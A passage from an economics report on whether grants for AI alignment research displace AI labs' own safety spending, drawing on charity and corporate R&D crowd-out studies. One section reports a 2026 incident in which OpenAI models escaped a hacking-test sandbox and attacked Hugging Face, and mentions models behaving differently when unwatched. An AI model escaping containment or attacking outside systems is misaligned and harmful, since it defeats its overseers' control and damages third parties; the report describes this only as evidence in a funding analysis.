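| Experiment | Change in tax | Crowd-out rate | Adjusted rate | Do the tests reject full crowding out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andreoni | 0 to 2 tokens | 71.5% | 84% | Yes |
| Chan and colleagues | 0 to 3 tokens | 66% | 82% | Yes |
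| Chan and colleagues | 0 to 5 tokens | 68% | 93% | No |
| Chan and colleagues | 3 to 5 tokens | 71% | 98% | No |

The two experiments agree closely in the first two rows, where their designs are most alike. In the other two rows, the adjusted rates are close to 100 per cent, but they do not prove that crowding out was complete, because a test on 240 choices per tax level can miss a small effect.

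If players enjoyed giving for its own sake, as the warm-glow model assumes, a tax of five tokens should have raised total contributions more than a tax of three. Chan and colleagues found no sign of this after allowing for the automatic effect, and concluded that the usual warm-glow model could not explain their data.

Another possible explanation Andreoni gave for the extra contributions is that some players may be willing to cooperate but afraid that others will take advantage of them, and the tax guarantees that everyone puts in at least two tokens. A levy on all labs would give them a similar assurance about their rivals, but this reason for incomplete crowding out wouldn't apply to a foundation's grant, which doesn't oblige any lab to spend anything. But a grant also leaves the labs' budgets intact, so it should displace slightly less of their spending than a tax does.

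### Donations to real charities

Early field studies compared national or state totals of giving and government spending, and estimated a crowd-out rate of about 5 to 28 per cent. But these totals combine many charitable causes, and a donor to a museum has no reason to react to a grant for a food bank. Kingma (1989), in *An Accurate Measurement of the Crowd-Out Effect, Income Effect, and Price Effect*, avoided this problem by matching households' gifts to public radio with government grants to individual stations. He estimated a rate of roughly 13 per cent, which became a benchmark. Manzoor and Straub (2005), in *The robustness of Kingma’s crowd-out estimate*, applied the same method to very similar data from 1996 and did not reproduce his result.

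A harder problem is that grants and donations often rise for the same reason. After a hurricane, both governments and private donors give more to the charities that help, which makes it look as if the grants had attracted the donations. Economists try to correct for this with an instrument, which is something that changes a charity's grants but has no other effect on its donations. Payne (1998) used total government payments to individuals in each US state as the instrument. In a simple regression, grants had practically no effect on donations. With the instrument, each dollar of grants reduced donations by about 50 cents.

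Ribar and Wilhelm questioned this instrument, because payments to individuals can reduce need and so reduce donations directly. They found no convincing alternative for their own study of 125 international relief and development organisations from 1986 to 1992, so they controlled for many other influences, such as changes of chief executive and yearly shifts in funding for each region and type of work. Their highest estimate of crowding out was 13 cents per dollar of government money, with a margin of error that reached 23 cents. The true figure could be higher if needs they did not measure were raising both government funding and donations.

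### Less fundraising after a grant

Donations may fall after a charity receives a grant because the charity asks for less money, even if donors are as willing to give as before. Managers often see fundraising as a necessary evil, since it takes resources away from the charity's work and watchdogs mark down charities that spend a lot on it.

Andreoni and Payne (2011), in *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?*, separated the two responses, using almost 40,000 tax returns from 8,062 American charities between 1985 and 2002. Their instruments for grants came from the seniority of each state's members of Congress, who may influence where federal money goes. They found that each dollar of grants reduced donations by 76 cents in total, and worked out the causes in three steps:

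1. A dollar of grants led a charity to spend 14 cents less on fundraising.
2. Each dollar spent on fundraising brought in about $5.64, so the cut cost the charity about 80 cents in donations.
3. Since donations fell by only 76 cents, donors themselves must have given about 4 cents more than the cut in fundraising alone would imply.

The charity also saved the 14 cents, so it had 62 cents less for other work before counting the grant. All these figures are uncertain. The margin of error around the 76-cent fall runs from roughly 20 cents to $1.30. Fundraising accounts for anywhere from about 70 per cent of the fall to more than all of it, depending on which types of charity the sample includes.

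Conversely, private donations seem to rise when grants shrink. In the mid-1990s the US government sharply cut the budget of the National Endowment for the Arts, its main arts funder. Dokko (2009), in *Does the NEA Crowd Out Private Charitable Contributions to the Arts?*, estimated that for each dollar lost, private donations to arts organisations rose by 50 to 60 cents. But the organisations also spent 25 cents more on fundraising, so their net gain was only 25 to 35 cents.

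### Grants as a signal of quality

Grants can also attract donations by showing that a charity is good. Most donors cannot easily judge a charity's work, but a government making a large grant has reason to look into it first. Donors who hear about the grant may conclude that the charity deserves their money too.

Heutel (2009), in *Crowding Out and Crowding In of Private Donations and Government Grants*, tested this idea on about 29,000 American social service charities from 1998 to 2003. In most of his regressions, an extra dollar of grants raised donations by about 15 to 30 cents. If donations rise because donors learn something from the grant, the effect should be strongest for the charities they know least about. Heutel did find more crowding in at younger charities, while grants reduced donations to those older than about 40 years. The evidence is only suggestive, because his instruments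 were weak and many of the main estimates narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

Heutel's study and Andreoni and Payne's both used tax returns from the same broad types of charity, and their estimates of how donors react to a grant are much closer than their headline results. Heutel held fundraising constant, so his rise of 15 to 30 cents should be compared with the 4-cent rise that Andreoni and Payne attributed to donors themselves, not with their headline 76-cent fall.

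Better-informed givers seem to react differently. In *Crowding Oot*, Andreoni and Payne (2013) examined more than 13,000 Canadian charities over up to 15 years, using data that separate gifts by individuals from those by foundations and other charities. Total crowding out was between 83 and 98 per cent, again mostly because the charities did less fundraising. With fundraising held constant, individuals gave more after a government grant, but foundations and other charities gave less, which accounted for about a third of all the crowding out. The likely reason is that foundations already know how good a charity is, so they learn little from a grant except that the charity now needs less from them.

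Crowding in can also happen without signals. Kotchen and Wagner found it among volunteers in US national parks, and their theory allows outside money to make a person's own contribution more rewarding. Public funding and volunteering may well be complements in the parks, since someone has to train volunteers and give them tools.

### Why the two kinds of study disagree

About two-thirds of the estimates that de Wit and Bekkers collected point to crowding out and one-third to crowding in. A newer review by Bredtmann and Martínez Flores (2023), *Does government spending crowd out voluntary labor and donations?*, also describes the evidence as mixed and finds little sign that government spending displaces gifts of time or money. The experiments are much more consistent. Their average of 64 cents has a margin of error of 6 cents either way, according to *Crowding-out or crowding-in* by de Wit,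 Bekkers and Wiepking.

Experiments find more crowding out than studies of real charities partly because they remove signals. Every player knows exactly what a token in the common fund is worth, so a forced contribution gives no information about quality. Experiments also leave out fundraising, but if anything that should make their rates lower, because fundraising cuts add to crowding out among real charities.

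The number of contributors also matters. Ribar and Wilhelm calculated an example in which people care mostly about the shared benefit and only a little about their own giving. Each dollar of tax-funded support displaces 70 cents of private giving when there is one donor, 37 cents when there are ten, 15 cents when there are fifty and 9 cents when there are a hundred. Experiments typically involve a handful of people, while a large charity has thousands of donors, so both sets of results could be right.

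Real donors also know very little about the grants that charities receive, so many of them cannot react. But uncertainty about the amount alone is probably not enough to hide complete crowding out. In another example, Ribar and Wilhelm considered a purely altruistic donor who expects the government to give $100. Crowding out disappears only if the standard deviation of the donor's estimate, a measure of its likely error, is $369.

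The remaining difference may come from errors in the field studies. When greater need raises both grants and donations, it hides crowding out, as Payne's results showed. Studies can also find crowding out where there is none. Heutel pointed out that if governments give less to charities with plenty of private money, grants and donations will move in opposite directions even if no donor has reacted to a grant. His estimates of how governments respond to private money were large but far too imprecise to show whether this effect exists.

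Both errors are likely in alignment research. An alarming failure of an AI model could lead foundations and labs to spend more, which would look like crowding in. A foundation that seeks to fund work that labs neglect will give most where lab spending is lowest, which would look like crowding out.

### What carries over to labs

The field average of about zero is a poor guide to how AI labs would respond, because it comes mostly from people who know little about the charities or their grants. Canadian foundations are a closer match because, like labs, they employ specialists and can find out what other funders are doing. These foundations gave less when a government grant arrived. But foundations give their money away, whereas a lab mostly pays for research that it carries out and uses itself.

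Labs also have little need for a foundation's opinion on alignment research, because their own researchers can read the same proposals and papers and know more than any outsider about the unreleased models. A lab probably learns little from a grant to a well-known group, but a grant could still draw its attention to a new group or an unfamiliar line of research. Grants to charities similarly seemed to help young ones most.

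The fundraising explanation hardly applies to a lab's in-house research, because no charity solicits that money. So the 76-cent figure is not a reliable forecast for labs, even though it happens to be close to the experimental rates. The explanation could apply to the smaller sums of money, computing credits and model access that labs give to outside researchers. A nonprofit that has just received $70 million from a foundation has less reason to spend months asking a lab for help, so the lab may give less.

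Each player in the experiments earned money from the group's total, much as a company benefits from research that anyone can use. The students resembled labs in this respect, but they were playing for about $13 each. They also saw their partners' total after every round, while labs can only guess at what their rivals spend.

The main difference between the experiments and AI labs is that, to a player, a token from the tax was worth just as much in the common fund as a voluntary one. For a lab, outside research may be a poorer substitute for its own, and its own may bring a private return. Both should lower the crowd-out rate below the 82 to 98 per cent that remains in the experiments after removing the automatic effect. None of these experiments or charity studies can show by how much, because none of them covered organisations that sell the results of their work.

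## Do public research grants make companies spend less on research?

Since the 1950s, economists have studied how public money affects companies' research budgets. Grants paid to a company seem to displace its own research spending if it has other ways to raise money, but not if it is young and short of cash. When a government pays for research at universities, companies tend to spend more on their own research if the universities train more researchers, and probably less if the universities produce more patented inventions. Published papers make little difference by themselves.

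Most outside money for alignment research goes to nonprofits and universities, so the studies of university research are the closer match. Companies can usually sell what their ordinary research produces, but this is less true of alignment research, so outside money probably crowds in less alignment spending than the industrial evidence suggests.

### Grants paid to the company

Suppose a company could carry out six research projects, each costing $1 million, with expected returns of 30, 20, 15, 12, 9 and 8 per cent. If capital costs the company 10 per cent, it pays for the best four. This is a simple case of the model that David, Hall and Toole (1999), in *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?*, used to organise 35 years of studies on research and development (R&D). The effect of a $1 million grant depends on which project it pays for and how easily the company can raise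 money:

| Situation | Projects without the grant | Projects with the grant | Change in the company's own spending | Crowd-out rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant pays for the 30% project; company can raise any amount at 10% | 4 | 4 | −$1 million | 100% |
| Grant pays for the 30% project; company has $2 million and cannot raise more | 2 | 3 | None | 0% |
| Grant pays for the 9% project; company can raise any amount at 10% | 4 | 5 | None | 0% |
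| Grant pays for the 30% project; investors take it as a good sign and accept 7% | 4 | 6 | +$1 million | −100% |

The leading labs are closest to the first row, because they can raise billions of dollars from investors. A grant to one of them would add little unless it paid for something the lab had decided against.

Public agencies should therefore look for the 9 per cent project, but David and colleagues point out that agencies are often under pressure to choose the 30 per cent one. Officials want to show a high rate of success, and the projects most likely to succeed are often those companies would have paid for anyway. A foundation could make the same mistake if it judged alignment research by how quickly labs adopt it.

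David and colleagues compared 33 sets of results, 11 of which showed that public money reduced private research spending overall. The share was much higher in studies of individual companies or their divisions (9 of 19) than in studies of industries or whole countries (2 of 14). The company-level studies are probably the better guide. A promising new technology attracts both public and private money, so in industry totals it can look as if the public money increased private spending. Public money can also raise researchers' pay, as the economist Austan Goolsbee found, so that companies spend more on the same amount of research.

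David and colleagues warned against drawing strong conclusions from a count of studies, because the studies covered different countries, periods and kinds of funding. According to reviews of later work, studies have become more likely to find that subsidies stimulate company research.

Most of the older studies that estimated the size of the effect found a modest one. Among the industry studies in the survey, one by Lichtenberg found that a federal dollar displaced 8 cents of private R&D, while Levin and Reiss found that it attracted between 7 and 74 cents. Mansfield and Switzer asked research executives at 25 companies about federal money for energy technology. An extra dollar led the companies to spend 6 cents more of their own over two years, but a one-dollar cut led them to spend 25 cents less over two years and another 19 cents less in the third. If AI labs reacted the same way, they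 would not replace the lost money when a foundation stopped giving.

Private spending can fall without a loss of research. Irwin and Klenow, also in the survey, studied American semiconductor companies that joined a government-supported research consortium. Members spent less on their own R&D, apparently because they no longer had to duplicate one another's work. Similarly, if two labs each planned to build the same alignment test and a nonprofit built it for both, the labs would spend less but the test would still get built.

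### Small-business awards in the United States

The best evidence on grants to companies comes from the Small Business Innovation Research programme, which requires large US agencies to reserve part of their research budgets for firms with fewer than 500 employees. Firms first compete for a small Phase 1 award to test an idea. The winners can then apply for a much larger Phase 2 award to develop it.

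*The Effects of Government-Industry R&D Programs on Private R&D* (Wallsten, 2000) examines whether these awards increase research or just go to firms that already do a lot of it. Wallsten's instrument was the programme's budget at each agency to which a firm could apply. Agencies must spend the whole budget, so a larger budget means more awards.

Wallsten's *The R&D Boondoggle*, an account of the study for general readers, reports that firms that won a Phase 2 award, worth about $500,000, cut their own R&D by about $530,000, a crowd-out rate of just over 100 per cent. Wallsten had data on 513 firms, but this result rests on only the 81 that were publicly traded, because other companies do not have to disclose their R&D spending. The margin of error runs from roughly 15 to 200 per cent, so the study shows that crowding out occurred but gives a very imprecise estimate of its size.

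Wallsten blamed the selection rules, which required officials to choose proposals for their technical merit and commercial promise, much as a private investor would. The 81 firms also had access to the stock market, so they are close to the case in the first row of the table above.

In *Financing Innovation*, Howell (2017) found a much more favourable result for smaller awards to younger firms. The study covered applicants to the US Department of Energy's part of the programme. Officials rank the applicants in each competition without knowing how many will win. On average, 11 firms apply and one or two receive an award. A firm just above the cut-off should be much like the one just below it, so any later difference between them is probably due to the grant.

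Winning a Phase 1 award, worth up to $150,000, roughly doubled a firm's chance of later getting venture capital. An earlier draft, Howell's *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (2014), reported a rise from 10 to 19 per cent. The award also raised revenue by about 15 per cent and employment by 19 per cent, according to Howell's *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (2019), a report for the department. Patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, rose by about 250 per cent.

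Phase 2 awards of up to $1 million had no detectable effect on revenue or employment, though they increased patents. Phase 1 awards helped experienced firms less, and each award a firm had already won reduced the effect on its patents by 20 per cent. Howell's research summary for the National Bureau of Economic Research, *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, reports that the grants appear to crowd out private investment among larger firms that win many awards.

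Howell did not measure the firms' own research spending, so her results do not give a crowd-out rate. But they fit Wallsten's if crowding out depends on whether a firm could have found the money elsewhere. Howell also found stronger effects among firms that had trouble raising finance. She concluded that investors were probably not treating the award as a sign of quality. If so, the fourth row of the table is not the main explanation, which leaves the second.

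A $150,000 grant made a big difference to an energy start-up, but it would cover only about two minutes of Anthropic's compute spending in the third quarter of 2026. So Howell's main result is relevant to new alignment organisations, many of which could not start without a grant, but it has little relevance to labs.

### Defence research

The strongest evidence of crowding in comes from defence. Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (*The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, 2019) found that when government-funded R&D in an industry or company rose by 10 per cent, privately funded R&D rose by 5 to 6 per cent. They used data on industries in many rich countries and on individual French companies. To isolate the effect of public funding, they relied on predicted changes in defence research, because military budgets depend much more on politics and wars than on industries' commercial prospects.

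Converting these percentages into a crowd-out rate requires knowing how much companies and the government already spend. If companies in an industry spend $100 million on research and the government spends $20 million, a 10 per cent increase in public money costs $2 million and adds $5 million to $6 million of private spending, or $2.50 to $3 per public dollar. If the government also spends $100 million, each extra public dollar adds only 50 to 60 cents.

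Defence research contracts encourage companies to spend their own money in two ways that grants to alignment nonprofits do not encourage AI labs to. David and colleagues note that companies can often learn from a research contract what the government will want to buy later, so they invest to win the sale. The contract can also pay for laboratories and specialised teams that the company then uses for its own projects. A closer parallel to a defence contract would be a government that paid for research on alignment tests and announced that it would buy only AI systems that passed them.

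Moretti and colleagues also found that government R&D in one country raised private R&D in the same industry abroad. British or Canadian money for alignment research could therefore affect spending at labs in California.

### Research outside the company

If a foundation pays a university for alignment research, a lab cannot use the money to cover its own costs and can only react to what the research produces.

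Drug companies spend more on research in response to public research. Toole, a co-author of the 1999 survey, matched public and company spending in seven classes of medical technology over 15 years. When the stock of public basic research was 10 per cent larger, companies spent about 5 per cent more on R&D six to eight years later. Toole's method did not fully rule out that the government and the companies were drawn to the same promising areas, though the long delay makes this less likely. If AI labs respond as slowly to alignment research, they have barely begun to react to the rapid growth in philanthropic funding since 2024.

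Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2015), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, dealt with that problem more directly. They used funding differences created by the US National Institutes of Health's (NIH) rigid rules for reviewing applications, which sometimes give one area of research more money than another for reasons unrelated to its promise. An extra $10 million of NIH funding led to 2.3 more private patents, and more than half of these were for diseases other than the ones the grants had targeted.

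This is good evidence that companies use public research, but it measures patents rather than spending. If public research makes a company's own work more productive, the company could file more patents while spending the same or even less. So the result shows that public and company research work well together in medicine, but it doesn't give a crowd-out rate.

Some historical evidence, however, points to crowding out. In *The Rise of Scientific Research in Corporate America*, Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2025) found that large American companies were most likely to invest in their own science in fields where American universities lagged behind the best work in the world. This suggests that companies took up research partly because nobody else was supplying it.

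Companies also fund research at universities, and this spending may be easier to displace. Howell's NBER summary describes a study of researchers at 22 American universities whose federal funding fell. Private funders seem to have replaced some of the lost money. The researchers then published less, especially basic work, and were half as likely to found a high-tech start-up but twice as likely to appear as an inventor on a patent. Companies often use contracts to claim the results of research they pay for, whereas the government usually does not. An alignment grant that replaced a lab's gift to a university would count as crowding out, but it could change the research by leaving the university free to publish.

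### Knowledge, people and inventions

Universities produce published papers, PhD graduates and patented inventions, and companies may respond differently to each. In *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D*, Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2023) studied these outputs separately, using data on 3,372 publicly traded American companies from 1986 to 2015.

They first worked out which university research was relevant to each company. For papers, they looked at the scientific fields in which the company had published. For people, they used a machine-learning program to find PhD dissertations whose summaries resembled the company's patents. For inventions, they counted university patents in the same technical classes as the company's own. They then compared the amount of relevant research of each kind with the company's patents, papers, R&D spending and number of scientists listed in a directory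 of distinguished researchers.

In a simple comparison, companies with more university patents relevant to their work also had more patents of their own. To rule out a shared cause, Arora and colleagues used an instrument based on changes in federal research budgets that came from the party make-up of the congressional subcommittees in charge of them. Budgets tend to be larger when Democrats hold more of the seats and when the majority is narrow, perhaps because a narrow majority has to bargain for votes. Each company's field depends on a different mix of agencies, so a political change affects some companies more than others.

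After this correction, the effect of university patents turned from positive to negative. The table shows what the estimates imply for an average company when one kind of university output rises by 10 per cent and the other two stay the same:

| University output that rises by 10% | Company patents | Company papers | Distinguished scientists employed | Company R&D spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
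| Patented inventions | −2.5% | −1.6% | −0.4% | −1.9% |
| PhD graduates | +3.4% | +1.4% | +0.5% | +2.2% |
| Published papers | +0.2% | −0.1% | +0.2% | +0.1% |

The last column matters most for crowding out, but its estimates are less certain than those for patents and papers. For university inventions, the margin of error runs from a fall of 3.9 per cent in company R&D to a rise of 0.1 per cent, so the effect is just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. For PhD graduates, the margin of error is a rise of between 0.7 and 3.7 per cent. In the bottom row, only the small effect on scientists is statistically distinguishable from zero.

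Arora and colleagues' headline figures are much larger. They report that an increase of one standard deviation in university inventions lowers company patents by 51 per cent, papers by 33 per cent and R&D spending by 38 per cent, while the same increase in PhD graduates raises them by 53, 22 and 33 per cent. But a standard deviation is unusually large in these data. For university inventions it is almost twice the average, so adding it to the average nearly triples the number of inventions available to the company. The headline figures also assume that the effect of a small change grows in proportion to the size of the change. Applying the formula they estimated to the whole increase in university inventions gives a fall in R&D spending of about 19 per cent instead of 38.

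PhD graduates probably raise company research by making good researchers easier and cheaper to hire. University inventions could lower it, either because a company licenses one instead of inventing something similar itself, or because a start-up uses one to compete with the company and makes its research less profitable. Arora and colleagues found that university inventions reduced companies' market value. Cheap licences should raise that value and new competitors should lower it, so competition appears to be the stronger effect.

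The results for published papers are surprising, because economists usually justify public science by pointing to knowledge that everyone can use. Arora and colleagues suggest that most companies can no longer make much use of a scientific idea until someone turns it into an invention or they hire a person who understands it. The effect may also take longer to appear. Arora and colleagues related company research to the papers available a year earlier, whereas Toole's drug companies took six to eight years to respond. The published version, *The Effect of University Science on Corporate Innovation*, accepted by *Management Science* in 2026, more cautiously reports little direct response at the time.

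The effects also varied by industry. University inventions reduced companies' publishing in other industries but not in the life sciences, which helps reconcile these results with those of Azoulay and colleagues. In computing and software, the industry closest to AI, university inventions had about as negative an effect on patents and papers as in the comparison group.

Companies at the technological frontier, defined as the tenth with the most novel patents in a given year, reacted differently. University inventions had practically no effect on how much they patented, and PhD graduates helped them more than they helped other companies. Arora and colleagues say this fits the growth of company research in AI. This result may be the most relevant to leading AI labs, which are surely frontier companies, but the definition of the frontier could produce part of the difference by itself. A company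 that files many patents in a year is also more likely to file many novel ones, and so to count as a frontier company in that year. These results also don't cover R&D spending.

### Which alignment grants resemble which?

A grant to a university group for theoretical work on alignment mainly pays for research that will be published. If labs responded like the average company, such grants would barely change their spending, and nearly all the grant money would add to total spending on alignment research. But labs are better than most companies at using published research, because they employ many people who read and write the same kind of paper. Companies' share of the papers at a leading machine-learning conference rose from 10 per cent in 2004 to 30 per cent in 2016. Labs are therefore more likely to respond to a paper, but they could either build on the idea or drop their own project on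 the same question.

Fellowships, courses and scholarships resemble the funding of PhD graduates, and they are the alignment grants most likely to crowd in lab spending. They do so only if they increase the number of researchers rather than just support people who would have entered the field anyway. Doctoral funding seems to increase the number of graduates. In *Essays on Corporate Science and Firms' Interactions with Academia*, Shvadron (2024) found that funding 100 dissertations produced about 80 additional domestic graduates. The effect on the labs also depends on how many of the new researchers join them, which the section "Does outside funding compete with labs for researchers or supply them?" covers.

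Of the work that alignment grants fund, finished tools are the most like university inventions. Examples are tests for deception, software for monitoring AI agents and methods for controlling untrustworthy models. A lab can use these tools instead of developing its own, so grants for them are the most likely to crowd out its spending.

University research is an imperfect match for alignment research, because universities patent their inventions and alignment groups mostly give theirs away. A free tool is a more attractive substitute than one that needs a licence. However, alignment nonprofits do not usually compete for a lab's customers, and university inventions seem to have hurt companies mainly through competition. It is hard to say which difference matters more, but the effect should be in the same direction, because in Arora and colleagues' model a company invents less when outside inventions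 become cheaper, even if nobody competes with it.

Most grants fall into more than one group. A doctoral student with a foundation grant may write a paper, release a tool with it and then join a lab. If university inventions and PhD graduates both increased by 10 per cent, the effects estimated above would almost cancel out, and company R&D would rise by about 0.3 per cent. But between 1986 and 2015, the stock of university patents relevant to the average company grew about thirtyfold, while the number of relevant PhD graduates rose by only two-thirds. Arora and colleagues estimate that together these changes reduced company patents by 1.5 per cent a year. A funder that moved its money from fellowships to finished tools could likewise start to reduce company spending instead of increasing it, even if its total budget stayed the same.

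### Research that a company cannot sell

Drug companies spend more after a public discovery because it may help them develop and sell a medicine. Suppose a university group discovers that AI models behave differently when nothing indicates that they are being watched. A lab would have to spend money to find out how far this affects its own models and to correct it. If customers or regulators do not demand the correction, the lab may get little in return. The lab then lacks the main reason drug companies have to spend more, so outside money is more likely to replace its spending, as it does in the theoretical model without a private return. Some alignment research does improve products, and the industrial evidence is a better guide to how labs respond to funding for that research.

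Nearly all these studies also measure a company's total research spending, while alignment funders are asking about one small part of it. If a lab responded to a grant by moving its own alignment money to capability research, its total R&D spending would not change, and the crowding out would not show up in a study like Wallsten's or Moretti and colleagues'.

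## Which alignment research would labs pay for anyway?

Even without outside funding, labs would pay for alignment research that makes their current products more useful or helps the labs avoid trouble with customers, courts and regulators. Outside funding can displace a lab's own spending on this research when the results are as useful to the lab as its own would be. Labs have much less reason to pay for theory, or for methods meant for far more capable systems, so grants for that work probably displace little lab spending.

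### How a profit-seeking lab decides

Suppose a lab cares only about profit. Safety research raises its profit by attracting customers and preventing accidents that could lead to lawsuits or new regulation, and capability research does so by making its models more powerful. The lab keeps moving money to whichever adds more profit per extra dollar, until the last dollar spent on each adds the same amount.

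In the table below, the last $10 million that the lab spends on capabilities earns it $15 million. Each row shows what another $10 million of the lab's own safety research would earn, in millions of dollars. The substitute is a $10 million outside project that does the safety research the lab would have done first, so the lab's own research earns less. The complement is a $10 million outside project whose methods make all the lab's own safety research a third more valuable.

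| The lab's own safety research | No outside work | With a substitute | With a complement |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $10 million | 30 | 22 | 40 |
| Second $10 million | 22 | 16 | 29 |
| Third $10 million | 16 | 12 | 21 |
| Fourth $10 million | 12 | 9 | 16 |
| Fifth $10 million | 9 | 7 | 12 |
| Lab's total spending | $30 million | $20 million | $40 million |

Without outside work, the lab spends $30 million on safety research, because another $10 million would earn it only $12 million. If the outside work substitutes for the lab's own, the lab spends $20 million on safety and moves the other $10 million to capabilities, a crowd-out rate of 100 per cent. If the outside work complements the lab's own, the lab spends $40 million on safety, a rate of −100 per cent.

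The crowding-out rate can also exceed 100 per cent. If three labs would each have spent $10 million on the same private research, a $10 million grant for a public version lets all three cut that spending. Their combined spending falls by $30 million, three times the grant, although the only research lost is duplicated work.

The example also shows that outside funding can crowd out a lab's spending even on commercially valuable research. In the theoretical models, a private return reduced crowding out because the lab could get it only by doing the research itself. The safety research in this table is very profitable, but the substitute fully displaces it because the lab profits from the result no matter who produces it. A product improvement therefore counts as a private return only to the extent that outside research could not have achieved it.

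If even the first $10 million spent on some kind of research would earn the lab less than $15 million, the lab spends nothing on it, so a grant for that research doesn't displace any of the lab's spending.

### Is commercially useful safety work pointless?

Some writers on AI safety argue that if labs already fund all the profitable safety work, anyone else who does such work has almost no effect, because it would have happened anyway. On this view, a lab's own employees also make little difference. If one researcher had not trained the model to refuse harmful requests, the lab would have hired another to do it. Outside work may even do a small amount of harm, since the lab can spend the money it saves on capabilities.

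The argument has exceptions. It applies much less to research that would help to prevent a catastrophe but does little for a lab's business, such as ambitious new approaches to aligning systems far beyond today's. Researchers who care about the problem may also do better work than commercial pressure demands, for example by fixing the cause of a model's deception instead of training away its visible signs. And some labs may spend more on safety than profit requires. (A separate argument, about safety work hiding warning signs, comes up in "Can outside safety research lead labs to take more risk?")

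Timing also weakens the argument. If a grant lets an outside group publish a method now that a lab would have developed next year, the method arrives a year earlier. That may matter a lot if dangerous systems arrive soon, but a grant for something a lab will produce in two months achieves very little.

The argument seems to require that labs already spend the most profitable amount on safety, and a recent accident casts doubt on that. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test of their hacking abilities and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*). *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in late May OpenAI had seen models escaping their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and had let the evaluation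 run.

An accident alone would not show that OpenAI was spending too little on safety, because even the most profitable amount would leave some risk. Continuing after a visible warning is better evidence of a mistake, though the mistake may have been in running the test rather than in the research budget.

OpenAI then increased its efforts. In August it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it was strengthening monitoring, alignment and security. A plan it published eight days later, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), includes faster work on alignment. The company had at first treated the attack mainly as a security problem, but it later concluded that its models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks, according to *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. So either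 OpenAI had underestimated what alignment research was worth to it, or the incident made that research worth more.

Outside funding can still crowd out a lab's spending when the lab underestimates the value of safety research. Suppose that the lab in the table thinks its safety research will earn a third less than it will. It expects $20 million from the first $10 million and just under $15 million from the second, so it spends only $10 million. If a grant pays an outside group to do the first piece of research, the lab spends nothing. The grant has then displaced all of the lab's safety spending, even though the lab was already spending far too little. Crowding out depends on whether the lab adjusts its budget to what it believes outsiders have done.

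A lab might not adjust its safety spending in response to grants. If managers gave safety research a fixed share of compute every year, a grant could change what the safety team worked on but not how much the lab spent. No lab has disclosed enough about its budgeting to show how much its safety spending responds to grants.

The argument also depends on outside work being as usable to a lab as its own. Often it isn't, when outsiders lack access to unreleased models and the lab's training process, so the lab keeps paying for the work that outsiders can't do.

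### When customers also pay for safety

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a related case mathematically. One company provides an AI model to several competing firms, which build it into their products, such as a travel agency's chatbot that sometimes gives customers bad legal advice. Such accidents cost the firms money, and both the provider and the firms can reduce them by collecting more data for safety training. The provider's data help every firm, while a firm's own data help only that firm but suit its product better.

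The provider moves first, and then each firm adds data until another example (a "data point") costs more than it saves. Tsoy finds that each firm collects

*k* = max(0, *K* − *n*^*ρ*)

where *n* is the amount of data from the provider, counting one point for the safety the model had to begin with. The exponent *ρ*, between 0 and 1, measures how well those data carry over to the firm's product. *K* is the level of protection at which the firm stops. It rises with the cost of accidents and falls with the cost of data.

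The table shows what happens if *ρ* is 0.5, so that the provider's data count for their square root, and *K* is 30.

| Data points the provider collects | Data points each firm collects | Each product's level of protection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 30 |
| 99 | 20 | 30 |
| 399 | 10 | 30 |
| 899 | 0 | 30 |
| 1,599 | 0 | 40 |

The provider's data make products safer only beyond the first 899 points, because every firm cuts its own collection by just enough to offset those 899.

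Tsoy's provider is an AI company, but the firms' formula does not depend on who collected the shared data. So labs that behaved like Tsoy's firms would respond in the same way if a foundation paid for safety data that several of them could use. A crowd-out rate in dollars could then be misleading. If the foundation paid for 99 points, each lab collected 9 fewer, and every point cost the same, three labs would together save only 27 per cent of what the foundation spent. Ten labs would save 91 per cent, but the products would be no safer than before in either case.

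The provider may also collect less data than would be best for the industry. In the basic model it bears none of the accident costs, but it benefits from safety because firms will pay more for a safer model. However, it has to pay for the data before the fees are settled, then bargains with each firm separately and keeps only part of what the data are worth. If it keeps half, charges a flat subscription and *ρ* is 0.5, it collects about a quarter of the amount that would maximise the industry's combined profits, as long as the firms are still adding data of their own. The firms would gain as a group by paying it to collect more, but they do not arrange this when each negotiates separately.

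In Tsoy's model, a government or foundation subsidy to the provider makes products safer only once the firms have stopped collecting data themselves. Until then, the provider collects more data and the firms collect less, which saves the industry money on duplicated effort but leaves accidents just as common.

A legal minimum for the safety of the firms' products, by contrast, raises protection to the required level if it is stricter than what the firms would have chosen. Outside data that helped firms meet the minimum would still displace their own data, because the firms have no reason to exceed it.

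Tsoy also considers making the provider liable for accidents. If the law merely transfers liability from the firms, the provider passes the cost back in higher fees and nobody changes how much they invest. New liability does encourage investment, but it also discourages it by making the industry less profitable. The first effect is stronger when more data can prevent most accidents.

Tsoy's model excludes catastrophic risks. It covers smaller errors, such as offensive output or unqualified advice, that become steadily rarer with more training data. The results are therefore most relevant to research with clear commercial value, and are little help in predicting whether a company would pay to prevent a disaster that would mostly harm other people.

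### What the labs published up to 2024

The papers that labs publish are a rough guide to the research they choose to fund. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected 80 papers on developing AI safely that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published from January 2022 to July 2024. They sorted the papers into 11 categories and considered three commercial reasons for a company to work on each: reputation, regulation and making its systems more useful.

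| Type of research | Papers | Commercial incentives that Delaney and colleagues inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 | Strong: makes models much more helpful |
| Interpretability | 19 | Indirect: may lead to better models and attract staff |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | Strong: fewer embarrassing failures, and access to high-stakes uses |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Strong: needed to satisfy regulators |
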